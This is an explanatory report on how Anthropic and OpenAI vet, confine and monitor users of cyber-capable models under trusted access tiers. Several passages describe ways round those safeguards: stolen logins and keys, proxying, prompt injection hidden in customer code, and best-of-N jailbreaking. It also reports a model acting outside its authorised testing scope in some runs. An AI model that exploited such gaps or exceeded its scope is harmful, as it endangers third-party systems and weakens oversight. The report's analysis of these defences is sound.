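Companies go through a Know Your Business (KYB) check, a counterpart to the Know Your Customer (KYC) checks that banks carry out on people. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in an intake form, and Persona emails the contact named on it to complete the KYB check. OpenAI then reviews the company's eligibility and suitability and decides whether to approve it for Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red or both.

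To verify a business, OpenAI asks for its legal name exactly as it appears in official records and a current address. It may also ask for a tax or registration number, business documents, and proof that the person submitting them can act for the company. It can check these details against registration or tax records and screen the company for legal and other risks.

Anthropic asks for similar business details, a photo ID from the person applying and possibly a selfie. It tells applicants to use an email address at their organisation's own domain, if the organisation has one. This helps show that the applicant belongs to the organisation, since a stranger can copy a company's registration number from a public register but would find it harder to get a company email address.

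A KYB check can show that a company exists and that the applicant has some connection to it, but it shows little about what the company does, because criminals can register companies too. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring small penetration testing firms that lack stronger proof to have been in business registers for at least a year. This stops someone from setting up a firm and applying within days, but an attacker could still wait a year or buy a dormant company.

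The check also doesn't cover everyone who gets access. Suppose the security engineer in the React example works for a retailer. The retailer's account owner or administrator submits one application, and Anthropic tells everyone else not to apply separately. The instructions require a passport only from the person who applies. When the engineer joins the approved group, her employer is vouching for her identity, job and good intentions.

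This is sensible, because an employer knows its staff far better than Persona does. But the approval is then only as reliable as the company's hiring and its choice of whom to include.

### Red teams and testing firms

Anthropic asks for more evidence for Red Team Access, which covers exploit development and authorised attacks. Imagine that a bank's own red team applies. The bank must first show that it has a serious security programme. It can use any of the following:

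- the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report
- a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months
- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, with which an auditor confirms that an organisation meets an international standard for managing information security
- a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether security controls worked over a period of time

These are evidence about the bank as a whole. A company can protect its data well and still have a mediocre red team, so Anthropic also asks for the team's name, leader and approximate size, plus one piece of evidence of its work, which can be public research, a redacted report of an internal test, or members' certificates in offensive security. These certificates include the OSCP, which requires candidates to break into practice machines, and CREST Registered Tester, which comes from an industry body that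 accredits security testers.

The bank must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If it operates critical infrastructure, it also provides its listing in a sector registry. A government red team provides the same evidence about its people and permissions, but doesn't have to prove that its organisation has a security programme.

An established testing firm needs less. One item in the firm's own name is enough for this part of the application:

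- the right to assign CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association
- a recent CVE credit, a public acknowledgement that the firm found a flaw
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

Besides its year-old registration, a smaller firm with none of these must have public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements in any of these categories doesn't guarantee approval.

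Anthropic prefers links to sources it can check for itself, such as a public registry or the certificate issuer's own page, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A redacted test report is weak evidence by that standard, because there is little left to check once the client's name and the technical details are blacked out, and anyone with a language model could write a plausible one. A client reference is better because Anthropic can contact the client.

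CVE credits have probably also become weaker evidence of skill. A firm could now use the public Claude Fable 5.1 to find a flaw, then cite the credit when applying for the restricted tier. The credit would still show that the firm had, at least once, reported a flaw instead of exploiting it.

Providers have good reasons to require skill, even though a skilled attacker is more dangerous than a clumsy one. People who attack systems for a living have a plausible need for the tier, and they may be less likely to damage a client's network by accident. The requirement also excludes novices, who might gain the most from a model that can write exploits for them. But it does little to stop a professional criminal who has kept a legitimate career.

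An applicant's authority to test a system is harder to check in advance than their skill, because permission is given for a particular test. A testing firm may take on a new client every week, so a list of authorised targets would soon be out of date. Anthropic therefore asks in-house teams to confirm that they have a procedure for getting permission. OpenAI relies on its terms of access and on legal attestations. Both companies rely on approved users to get permission for each later target.

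Anthropic also relies partly on employers to assess intent. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must attest that it carries out background checks. These can reveal a criminal record or a false work history, but not bad intent in someone who hasn't done anything wrong yet. Anthropic doesn't say how thorough the checks must be.

### An applicant for Specialized Access

A team that tests the systems banks use to transfer money to each other would have to provide proof of authority and explain why Red Team Access isn't enough. This test of need keeps the group with the most dangerous access small, even if every applicant is honest.

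The organisation must attest to the same security controls as a red team, plus a single company login and managed devices with malware protection.

Anthropic doesn't say what the US government contributes to the joint review. The government could plausibly answer questions that a private company can't, such as whether a power grid operator really asked for the test or whether a foreign intelligence service is behind the applicant. Those answers would be the closest either scheme comes to independent evidence of intent, although they would depend on what the government knows.

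The collaboration has drawbacks. Decisions take longer than for Red Team Access, and applicants can't tell how much the government's opinion affects the outcome, or whether the government considers anything besides security. A foreign operator may be at a disadvantage, since the American government probably has less information about it.

### What vetting errors do to a pool of applicants

When attackers are rare, even accurate vetting can reject many more honest applicants than attackers. The following example is invented because Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages don't give refusal rates or the number of attackers who got through.

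Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore rejects 45 malicious applicants and 995 legitimate ones, and approves 8,960 people, five of whom are malicious.

This is a good result for the developer, because only one in 1,792 approved users is malicious, compared with one in 200 applicants. But the developer also turned away 22 legitimate applicants for each attacker it stopped, so about 96% of the people it refused are legitimate.

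The number of legitimate applicants refused for each attacker stopped depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants who are malicious. Here, vetting wrongly refuses 10% of the 9,950 legitimate applicants and stops 90% of the 50 attackers, which gives (9,950 × 0.10) ÷ (50 × 0.90), or about 22. The next table keeps the accuracy of vetting the same and changes only the number of attackers among the 10,000 applicants.

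| Malicious applicants | Attackers approved | Legitimate applicants refused | Legitimate applicants refused per attacker stopped | Attackers among approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 999 | 111 | 1 in 8,992 |
| 50 | 5 | 995 | 22 | 1 in 1,792 |
| 500 | 50 | 950 | 2 | 1 in 172 |

The same process looks wasteful in the top row and worthwhile in the bottom one. A developer that doesn't know its base rate can't tell which row applies to it, and it can't work out the rate by counting the attackers it catches, because it never sees the ones it misses.

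The base rate probably also differs between tiers, since attackers have more reason to apply for a tier where the model will write exploits. Vetting itself may lower the base rate by deterring attackers from applying. A criminal who gives up when asked for a passport is not counted in the figures, so a scheme that deters attackers well could end up near the top row and seem to achieve almost nothing.

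Repeat applications change the result again. The figures assume that everyone who fails reapplies after Anthropic's seven-day wait, and that each review is independent of earlier ones and has the same error rates. They are averages, so some include fractions of a person.

| Round | Applicants | Share who are malicious | Legitimate applicants approved | Attackers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 8,955 | 5 |
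| 2 | 1,040 | 4.3% | 896 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 140 | 29% | 90 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 46 | 79% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 34 | 97% | 1 | 3.3 |

The second round is worthwhile because it corrects about 900 wrongful refusals and lets in only four or five more attackers. By the fifth round, nearly everyone still applying is an attacker, and about 20 of the original 50 attackers have got in. Five rounds would take a little over a month if applicants waited seven days between rounds and each decision met Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access.

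A developer could therefore allow a retry or two, then ask for much stronger evidence. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention a limit on the number of applications, though the company may well keep count privately.

An applicant who sends the same documents to the same reviewer again will probably get the same answer, so retrying without changes will help nobody. Anthropic recommends reapplying mainly to people whose circumstances have changed or who have better evidence. This favours legitimate applicants, who can often find a missing certificate. But an attacker can also learn from a refusal and apply again with a better forgery or using somebody else's company.

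OpenAI has been stricter. In August it allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification. By late November applicants could try again if the verification system offered them another attempt, but support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for attackers to work out what to fix, but also for honest applicants, such as one whose company name didn't quite match the official register.

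## How is an approved tier confined to the right users and deployments?

Suppose a developer approves a retailer with 20,000 employees, 30 of whom do security work. The others don't need a model that writes exploits, and giving them access would create more accounts for an attacker to steal. The retailer may also use the developer's models elsewhere, such as in a chatbot for shoppers. The relaxed safeguards should apply only to those 30 people, and only for security work on systems they are authorized to test.

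The harm from a stolen login depends on its tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack scenarios, five times each under each set of safeguards. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. A thief could clearly do far more with a Red Team login than with a Defense login, though ten scenarios is a small sample and one of them could account for all four successes under Defense Access.

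### One request, from login to answer

In most organisations, approval has no effect until an administrator decides who gets the access. Take a bank whose red team has written a program that uses GPT-6 Cyber to test the bank's payment website. According to OpenAI, the program gets the relaxed model only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. OpenAI has approved the bank for Daybreak Red. The approval covers a named API organisation (the bank's account for software access), so a subsidiary's separate account doesn't inherit it.
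2. OpenAI has also approved the bank for GPT-6 Cyber, which Red approval doesn't include.
3. The request belongs to an API project with Daybreak Red switched on. A project is a compartment within the organisation, with its own members and settings. Only an owner of the whole organisation can switch Red on, and nobody can do so for the default project.
4. The request carries an API key from that project. The key is a secret string that a program sends instead of logging in.
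5. The request comes from a network address on the bank's allowlist, the list of addresses OpenAI accepts.
6. The request names GPT-6 Cyber as the model and sets the Daybreak option to Red.

Even then, the model or a remaining filter may refuse.

A tester can also use Daybreak Red through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with her ChatGPT login. She signs in through the bank's single sign-on, and a workspace owner must have given her a role that includes Daybreak Red. She then has to turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. The bank configures this access separately from its API projects, so if it removes her role when she changes jobs, a project key she copied earlier could still work until someone revokes it.

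Anthropic has fewer layers. In the Console, its site for API customers, an administrator assigns the tier to a workspace, which is similar to an OpenAI project. In Claude Enterprise, an owner assigns it to a custom role. Anthropic excludes the default workspace from the tier, probably because a company's ordinary traffic is most likely to be there. Anthropic's instructions don't mention a switch for individual requests.

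OpenAI's request setting mostly prevents accidents. With older models, a program that leaves out the setting gets the highest Daybreak tier available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets standard safeguards instead. With the newer models, a developer who writes a routine script in the red team's project and forgets about Daybreak therefore doesn't get relaxed safeguards by mistake. But someone who steals the key can still add the setting.

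To check that access works, OpenAI suggests asking the model to write and test an exploit for the React flaw on a local machine. A refusal doesn't prove that the set-up is wrong. The test shows only whether approved users have access, so a careful administrator would also send the same prompt from an account that shouldn't have access and check that the model refuses.

### Limits on the number of people

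If an organisation exceeds Anthropic's cap of 75 approved users for Red Team Access or 25 for Specialized Access, every workspace loses the programme's access until the number is back within the cap. One extra user can therefore stop the whole team's work. The penalty is harsh, but it gives everyone on the team a reason to object to unnecessary additions.

Every organisation administrator counts towards the cap, even one who never uses Claude for security. A company with 26 administrators couldn't use Specialized Access in the Console. This encourages companies to have fewer administrators, which is useful because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could grant access to others. But two people sharing one login would count as one user.

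For the two upper tiers, organisations may add only members of the team named in the application. Defense Access has no default cap, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user automatically. Anthropic advises companies not to give cyber access to employees who don't do security-related work, but a company on a Team plan can follow that advice only by switching plans or keeping those employees off the account.

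### Stolen logins and leaked keys

The two companies publish different security requirements for each level of access.

| Access | Login | API keys | Devices and networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access before 15 December 2026 | Multi-factor authentication | Must expire within seven days | None given |
| Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | Not allowed | None given |
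| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant, with company-domain accounts | Turned off | Organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls |
| Specialized Access | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on | Turned off | As for Red Team, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Physical security key | None given | None given |
| Daybreak Blue, organisations | None given | Must belong to an enabled project | None given |
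| Daybreak Red | Single sign-on | Must belong to an enabled project | None given |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Single sign-on | Must belong to an enabled project | Address allowlist for API use, by default |

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, often a code sent to a phone. This stops a thief who has only the password, but a fake login page can collect the code too and relay it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods use a cryptographic key that works only with the real site's address, so a fake page can't collect anything reusable.

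OpenAI's rule for individuals also makes sharing an account harder by requiring a physical key whose secret can't be copied or synced to another device. OpenAI checks the key's model during registration. To let a friend in, an approved researcher must hand over the key or log in for them. OpenAI also turns off password logins and codes sent by email or text message, since a thief would otherwise use those instead. Account recovery involves a 48-hour wait. A researcher who disables these protections can lose Daybreak approval and have to verify their identity again.

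None of this helps much if malware takes over a computer after its user has logged in. Anthropic's device requirements for the upper tiers address that risk. Single sign-on lets a company end a former employee's access to everything connected to it by closing one account. OpenAI asks more of an individual with Blue than of a company with Blue in its written requirements, though it may impose further conditions during onboarding.

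API keys work for whoever holds them, and developers sometimes publish code with keys left in it. If keys expire after seven days, one found in an old repository is probably useless. But a key stolen at a random point in its life still works for three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time for an attack.

Anthropic plans to end the use of API keys in Defense Access on 15 December 2026 and recommends workload identity federation instead. With federation, the customer's cloud or identity system gives a program a signed token that confirms its identity. The program exchanges the token for a temporary pass to the model, so there is no long-lived secret to leak. An attacker who controls the program's server could still get new passes.

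Anthropic's rules on API keys for the two upper tiers are inconsistent. Applicants must attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the Console instructions require keys to be turned off. The Console enforces the stricter rule by keeping a workspace inactive until its keys are off. For the rules on devices and outbound connections, Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation.

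OpenAI still uses project keys, and any ordinary project member can create one, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. The organisation's owner decides which project gets relaxed safeguards, but any member of that project can then create a key and give it to somebody outside. A company can watch for new project keys in OpenAI's audit log, which records each one.

An address allowlist makes a leaked key much less useful. A thief who copies the bank's key can use it only by sending requests through the bank's network, though a dishonest employee may already be able to do that. OpenAI lists the allowlist requirement only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a leaked key for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which also refuses very little, could work from anywhere unless the customer restricts it. Requiring an allowlist for both models would be an easy improvement.

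Anthropic's "outbound network controls" presumably limit what the customer's own machines can connect to. They could also keep an AI agent that is testing one system from connecting to someone else's system.

Logins and network rules can't establish whether an approved tester has permission to attack a particular target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. When OpenAI left out the deployment safety instructions, the model went outside its scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't cover testers who lie about the scope.

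### Work for customers

A deployment can also need its own approval, even when every employee who uses it already has access. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of use, mainly by who can direct the model.

| Use | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Approved staff | There is no customer | Every approved tier includes it |
| Managed service | The security firm's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Separate approval for each service |
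| Constrained product | The firm's software | Output for a defined defensive task | Separate approval, Defense Access only |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly the model's raw output | No applications yet |

Misusing a model often takes several attempts. An attacker may ask for an exploit, find that it doesn't work, then paste in the error message and ask for a correction, or rephrase a request that the model refused. A customer of a managed service can't do this, because an employee of the firm running the service decides what to ask the model and what to give the customer. A customer might still fool the employee by falsely claiming to own a system, so the firm has to check the customer's authority, much as the developer checked the firm.

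A constrained product replaces that employee with software. Anthropic's example is a tool that uses a Mythos model to suggest patches but gives the customer no way to ask for an exploit. The customer still supplies the code, though, and could hide instructions to the model in it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the threats that users pose. The developer therefore needs the product to restrict inputs as well as outputs. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* describes a similar product that gives customers bounded outputs and no direct access to OpenAI's cyber capabilities.

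Even a finished output can be dangerous, as with the lists of flaws that Claude Security produces. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists an Elastic product that helps security teams sort alerts, which is of little use to an attacker. It also lists a Sophos product that checks whether an attacker could exploit a path into a system and cites the evidence. Someone who pointed the Sophos product at another company's network would learn a great deal about how to break in, without writing a prompt. For products like this, limiting which systems a customer can examine matters at least as much as hiding the model.

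OpenAI's ban on client work under ordinary Daybreak access also covers resale, embedding the model in a product, and proxying, which means forwarding other people's requests. Through a proxy, one approved firm could sell the relaxed model to thousands of strangers while OpenAI saw only the firm's account. The exception is the partner programme, where OpenAI, like Anthropic, allows managed services run by the partner's staff and products with limited functions.

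Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in how powerful a tier they let products use. Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access. OpenAI's partners can use Blue or Red, according to an OpenAI announcement carried by Pipeline, and OpenAI says Cisco is testing both in its security scanners. Anthropic's limit is safer while developers have little experience with such products, because a flaw in a Defense product exposes a model that still blocks most attacks. But the limit also means a company without a red team has to hire people for work that a Red-based product might do more cheaply.

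The two companies also review products differently. Anthropic asks the firm how its service or product works and who will use it, requires a company officer to sign off, and aims to decide in about a week. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and validate their products, including the safeguards. They probably learn more about each product this way, but it would be hard to do for thousands of small firms.

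A firm that has internal access and also serves customers must keep its internal and customer traffic separate. In Anthropic's Console, it can put customer traffic in a workspace where safeguards aren't relaxed. A Team plan can't be divided, so Anthropic tells firms not to serve customers from the account until Anthropic has approved the service. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

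### Access through cloud platforms

Many companies buy Claude or GPT models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. The provider handles much of the account management, and the model's developer may know the customer only as an account number. Ansari points out that a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it are often separate parties, any of which could misbehave. Identity checks were easier to design for training AI models, where a few large customers rent computers for long jobs, than for deployed models, which receive a huge number of small requests, many of them from programs.

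Anthropic ties its approval to the cloud account. An administrator signs in to Anthropic's verification portal, proves control of the account by completing a set-up step in it, such as running a command, and then switches on the approved tier. This shows that the account belongs to the approved organisation, but the organisation's own cloud permissions will largely determine which employees can use the tier. Anthropic describes its seat counter only for the Console, so it isn't clear how it would detect a 76th user outside it. Anthropic advises customers to keep each tier in a separate workspace, role or cloud account.

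The cloud provider may not pass on everything that Anthropic wants to see. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic's programme requires by default, so the programme is open there only to organisations with a data retention exemption. Anthropic keeps the least data from these customers, but it had already agreed to exempt them.

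Customers must still enrol with OpenAI before using Daybreak on Bedrock, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Each tier has its own model name on Bedrock, so a company could use Amazon's permissions to limit which employees can call the relaxed model, provided it sets those permissions correctly.

Smaller platforms built on Claude can add another company between Anthropic and the user. Their customers can apply for Defense or Red Team Access through an enrolment link from the platform. Ansari concludes that most of the controls he examined are technically available but work only if the company deploying the model cooperates. His ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. A lack of cooperation seems a more pressing concern with a small platform than with Amazon or Google, because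 a small platform may have less to lose by concealing who its users are.

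## What does monitoring add?

Vetting and account security determine who can send requests to a model with relaxed safeguards. The developer has to monitor use to find out what approved people do with their access and whether anyone else has started using their logins. It can check each request separately or look for patterns across many requests.

### Checks on a single request

A per-request check can stop a harmful answer before the user receives it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a check with two stages. A fast classifier flags messages related to biology or cybersecurity. A second, specially trained model then compares the answers to those messages with a list of dangerous kinds of help and blocks an answer if the risk is too high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer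 is coming, the system pauses the text until another check clears or blocks it.

These checks allow some dangerous requests and refuse some harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's newer safeguards caught more dangerous requests but wrongly refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. Both results include the model's own refusals, so they don't measure the classifiers alone.

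OpenAI tests its cybersecurity and biology monitors on a set of difficult cases, some from real traffic and some invented. This helps find weaknesses, but it can't show how often the monitors make mistakes on ordinary requests.

### Patterns across many requests

Even a perfect per-request check would miss an attack in which no single request looks harmful. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student might ask either question, but the two together could suggest a planned break-in.

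Cross-session monitoring looks for such connections. The table shows four kinds of misuse it might reveal.

| Misuse | What one request may look like | What many requests may show |
|---|---|---|
| A job split into pieces | A general question about remote access | Questions about one company's flaws, entry points and alarms |
| Repeated attempts to get past a refusal | An oddly worded request that the model refuses | Hundreds of versions of the same request |
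| A stolen login or key | Work that the account is approved to do | A sudden change in targets, working hours or volume |
| Coordinated accounts | A small task from an unremarkable account | Several accounts working on the same target |

The second row describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps varying a prompt until one version works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites it as a reason to examine more than single requests. The other signals are illustrative, because developers have good reason not to publish exactly what they look for.

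Stolen logins matter especially for trusted access because the thief gets the access the victim was vetted for. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, staff or clients, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

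Monitoring that compares a customer's requests over time requires the developer to keep the content of earlier requests. A record of times and volumes would show that an account had become busier, but not that it had started probing another company's network. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) judged each interaction individually.

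Stored content also lets a developer repeat a check that failed the first time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking biology classifiers were off for outside contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic had no record of what the classifiers would have flagged. According to ai.rud.is, the company later used a newer model to search the transcripts it had kept, and found no concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that didn't come from safety testing.

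### Why it often comes too late for the first harmful act

A pattern takes several requests to form, so the model may have answered some of them before the developer notices it. Whether the developer can still prevent harm depends on how much more help the attacker needs.

Reviewers may have time to stop someone from building a biological weapon. OpenAI expects that such a person would need repeated, tailored help at many steps, so a ban halfway through could prevent the attack. Cyberattacks can be much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opened the flag the next morning would be too late to protect that victim but could still protect others.

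In the same set of cases, an attacker used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic disrupted the activity but doesn't say when it first noticed it. Defense Access's seven-day limit on keys would have cut the three weeks to one at most, even if nobody had detected the theft, though the attacker could have stolen another key.

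The cases in that report took place between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly reassuring, but a company can count only the misuse it detects, and Mythos had few users.

Monitoring can fail to detect unauthorized use. In one incident, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. The route had been open for several weeks, and the contractors could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. However, the contractors used a separate platform, so the incident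 is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its customers.

### From a flag to a ban

At OpenAI, the process starts when an account crosses a risk threshold in the monitoring system. Repeated attempts to chain exploits and large-scale searches for vulnerabilities can count towards that threshold. The account may then get a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person examines it. OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, removing its access to advanced cyber or biology capabilities, or suspending or banning it. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply for trusted access.

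Banning a company's account can affect many innocent people if its app has thousands of users. OpenAI therefore lets API customers attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole app. This only helps if the customer uses the identifiers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how long it takes to flag a misused customer account, review the flag or restrict the account. The closest public figures are OpenAI's targets for its own training and testing of models, not for customers' accounts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

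Figures on accuracy are nearly as scarce. The companies don't say what share of flags reviewers confirm, or how often they restrict someone's access by mistake. Anthropic publishes totals for bans across all its products. From January to June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. If Anthropic decides appeals correctly, the share of mistaken bans is probably between these figures, because wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal, but some don't. The totals also include bans for reasons such as using Claude from an unsupported country, so they can't show how often Anthropic mistakes a security engineer for a criminal.

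### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, on every platform that offers them. The requirement also covers the public Fable models. The change affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Those organisations can turn on retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others if they buy directly from Anthropic. A bank could then use Mythos for security testing without letting Anthropic store its lawyers' conversations with an older model. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic didn't impose the retention requirement on its latest Opus model.

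Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Each access is logged, and the reviewers can't alter or suppress the log. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get audit logs showing who has had access. Other customers have to trust Anthropic's account of what its reviewers read.

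Anthropic's best argument for applying rules against misuse to reputable customers is that someone else may be using their accounts. Although a bank's good reputation makes its staff more trustworthy, it also makes the bank's login more valuable to a thief. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from businesses, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

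The case for applying the rule only to the strongest models is more speculative. Every cyber case in the September misuse report involved a Haiku, Sonnet or Opus model, for which ZDR is still available. Anthropic argues that similar misuse of a Mythos-class model could do much more damage. That is plausible, but the rule is a precaution against misuse that Anthropic has yet to find.

### The objections of regulated customers

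*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of them. Willing says that storing proprietary data in this way violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That claim is probably too broad, because the GDPR allows a supplier to store personal data under a suitable contract, though meeting the conditions can take a lot of work.

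The customers Anthropic consulted had practical objections to both the storage and the review. If another company stores their data, they may have to notify all their own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Human review is a problem because some organisations can show privileged legal material, confidential financial information or drug-safety reports only to people with the right training and clearance, which their own staff have but Anthropic's reviewers don't. A tamper-proof log doesn't solve this, because it only records that an outsider has read the document.

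In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. But it called the policy essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

OpenAI didn't follow. Later that month it promised eligible businesses zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models and previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect patterns without giving OpenAI the underlying conversations. In September Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable as a temporary measure. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic began releasing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in November, which still requires data to be stored for 30 days but lets customers store it themselves.

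Both companies therefore accept that they need to look at more than one interaction to detect some attacks. They mainly had to settle who would hold the data and who could read it.

### Why vetted users have to accept monitoring

Anthropic was less flexible about its most restricted models. The temporary zero-data-retention offer in its *Covered Models* names only Fable models, not Mythos. Anthropic's cyber programme also requires human review of automated flags by default. OpenAI says that its trusted access programmes "do not remove monitoring".

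Even the users who have passed the most checks need monitoring, because relaxing a tier's safeguards removes much of the protection that works immediately. The Red Team Access safeguards, for instance, blocked none of the attacks in Anthropic's test. If someone steals a Red Team login, monitoring may be the only remaining safeguard that can reveal the theft.

Vetting can also approve the wrong person. One of the attackers in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. On an application, those payments would have looked like evidence of honest work. By reviewing stored requests, the developer may be able to correct such a mistake. The requests can also help show whether a tester went beyond the systems a client had agreed to have tested.

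### Moving users to a stricter level

Monitoring can also lower a user's access below the normal public level. OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into GPT-6 Astra, so it can restrict particular accounts without a separate version of the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the stricter boundary is for users flagged as potentially high risk.

For those users, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it normally gives the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also gives its monitoring systems more context about these accounts, so they can catch misuse they would otherwise miss. A cautious downgrade is less harmful than a mistaken ban because the user can still do ordinary work. Downgrading also lets OpenAI act on weaker evidence.

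OpenAI doesn't publish how many users it has downgraded, how long the restrictions last or how many of those users turned out to be harmless. The harmless ones could plausibly include an independent researcher who asks a lot of questions about exploits. OpenAI might invite her to apply for a higher tier or move her to a lower one, depending on how it interprets those questions. It calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool" and says this is partly why it expanded trusted access.

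### Alerts for people whose job is to attack systems

Approval also complicates monitoring, because work that looks suspicious from an ordinary user is routine for a red team. In OpenAI's September tests, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming tasks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

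These are completion rates, not alert rates. But if alerts followed the same boundary as the standard safeguards, more than nine in ten of these tasks would trigger one. At a bank where 20 testers each sent 50 such requests a day, that would mean over 900 alerts daily. A reviewer who had already dismissed 800 of them might well dismiss one triggered by a thief.

For approved accounts, raising alerts only for departures from the work that the developer approved is better than turning alerts off, which would spare the reviewers but leave stolen logins unnoticed. If a retailer's red team has always tested the retailer's own website, a request to attack a hospital should raise an alert, but a request for another exploit for the website should not. The developer would need to know which systems belong to the retailer and keep enough history to know what is normal for the team.

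This would be much harder with a penetration testing firm, because its targets change with each client. The firm could register each target before testing it, but it may have promised not to reveal its clients' names.

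## By what rule do several safeguards make one access level?

A developer that has vetted an applicant, secured their login and set up monitoring still has to decide whether a particular request gets the relaxed model. The safeguards have no common unit of measurement. An applicant passes or fails an identity check, a classifier misses some share of attacks, and a cap on users is a number of people. Any developer with access tiers therefore uses some rule to combine the safeguards, even if it is unwritten.

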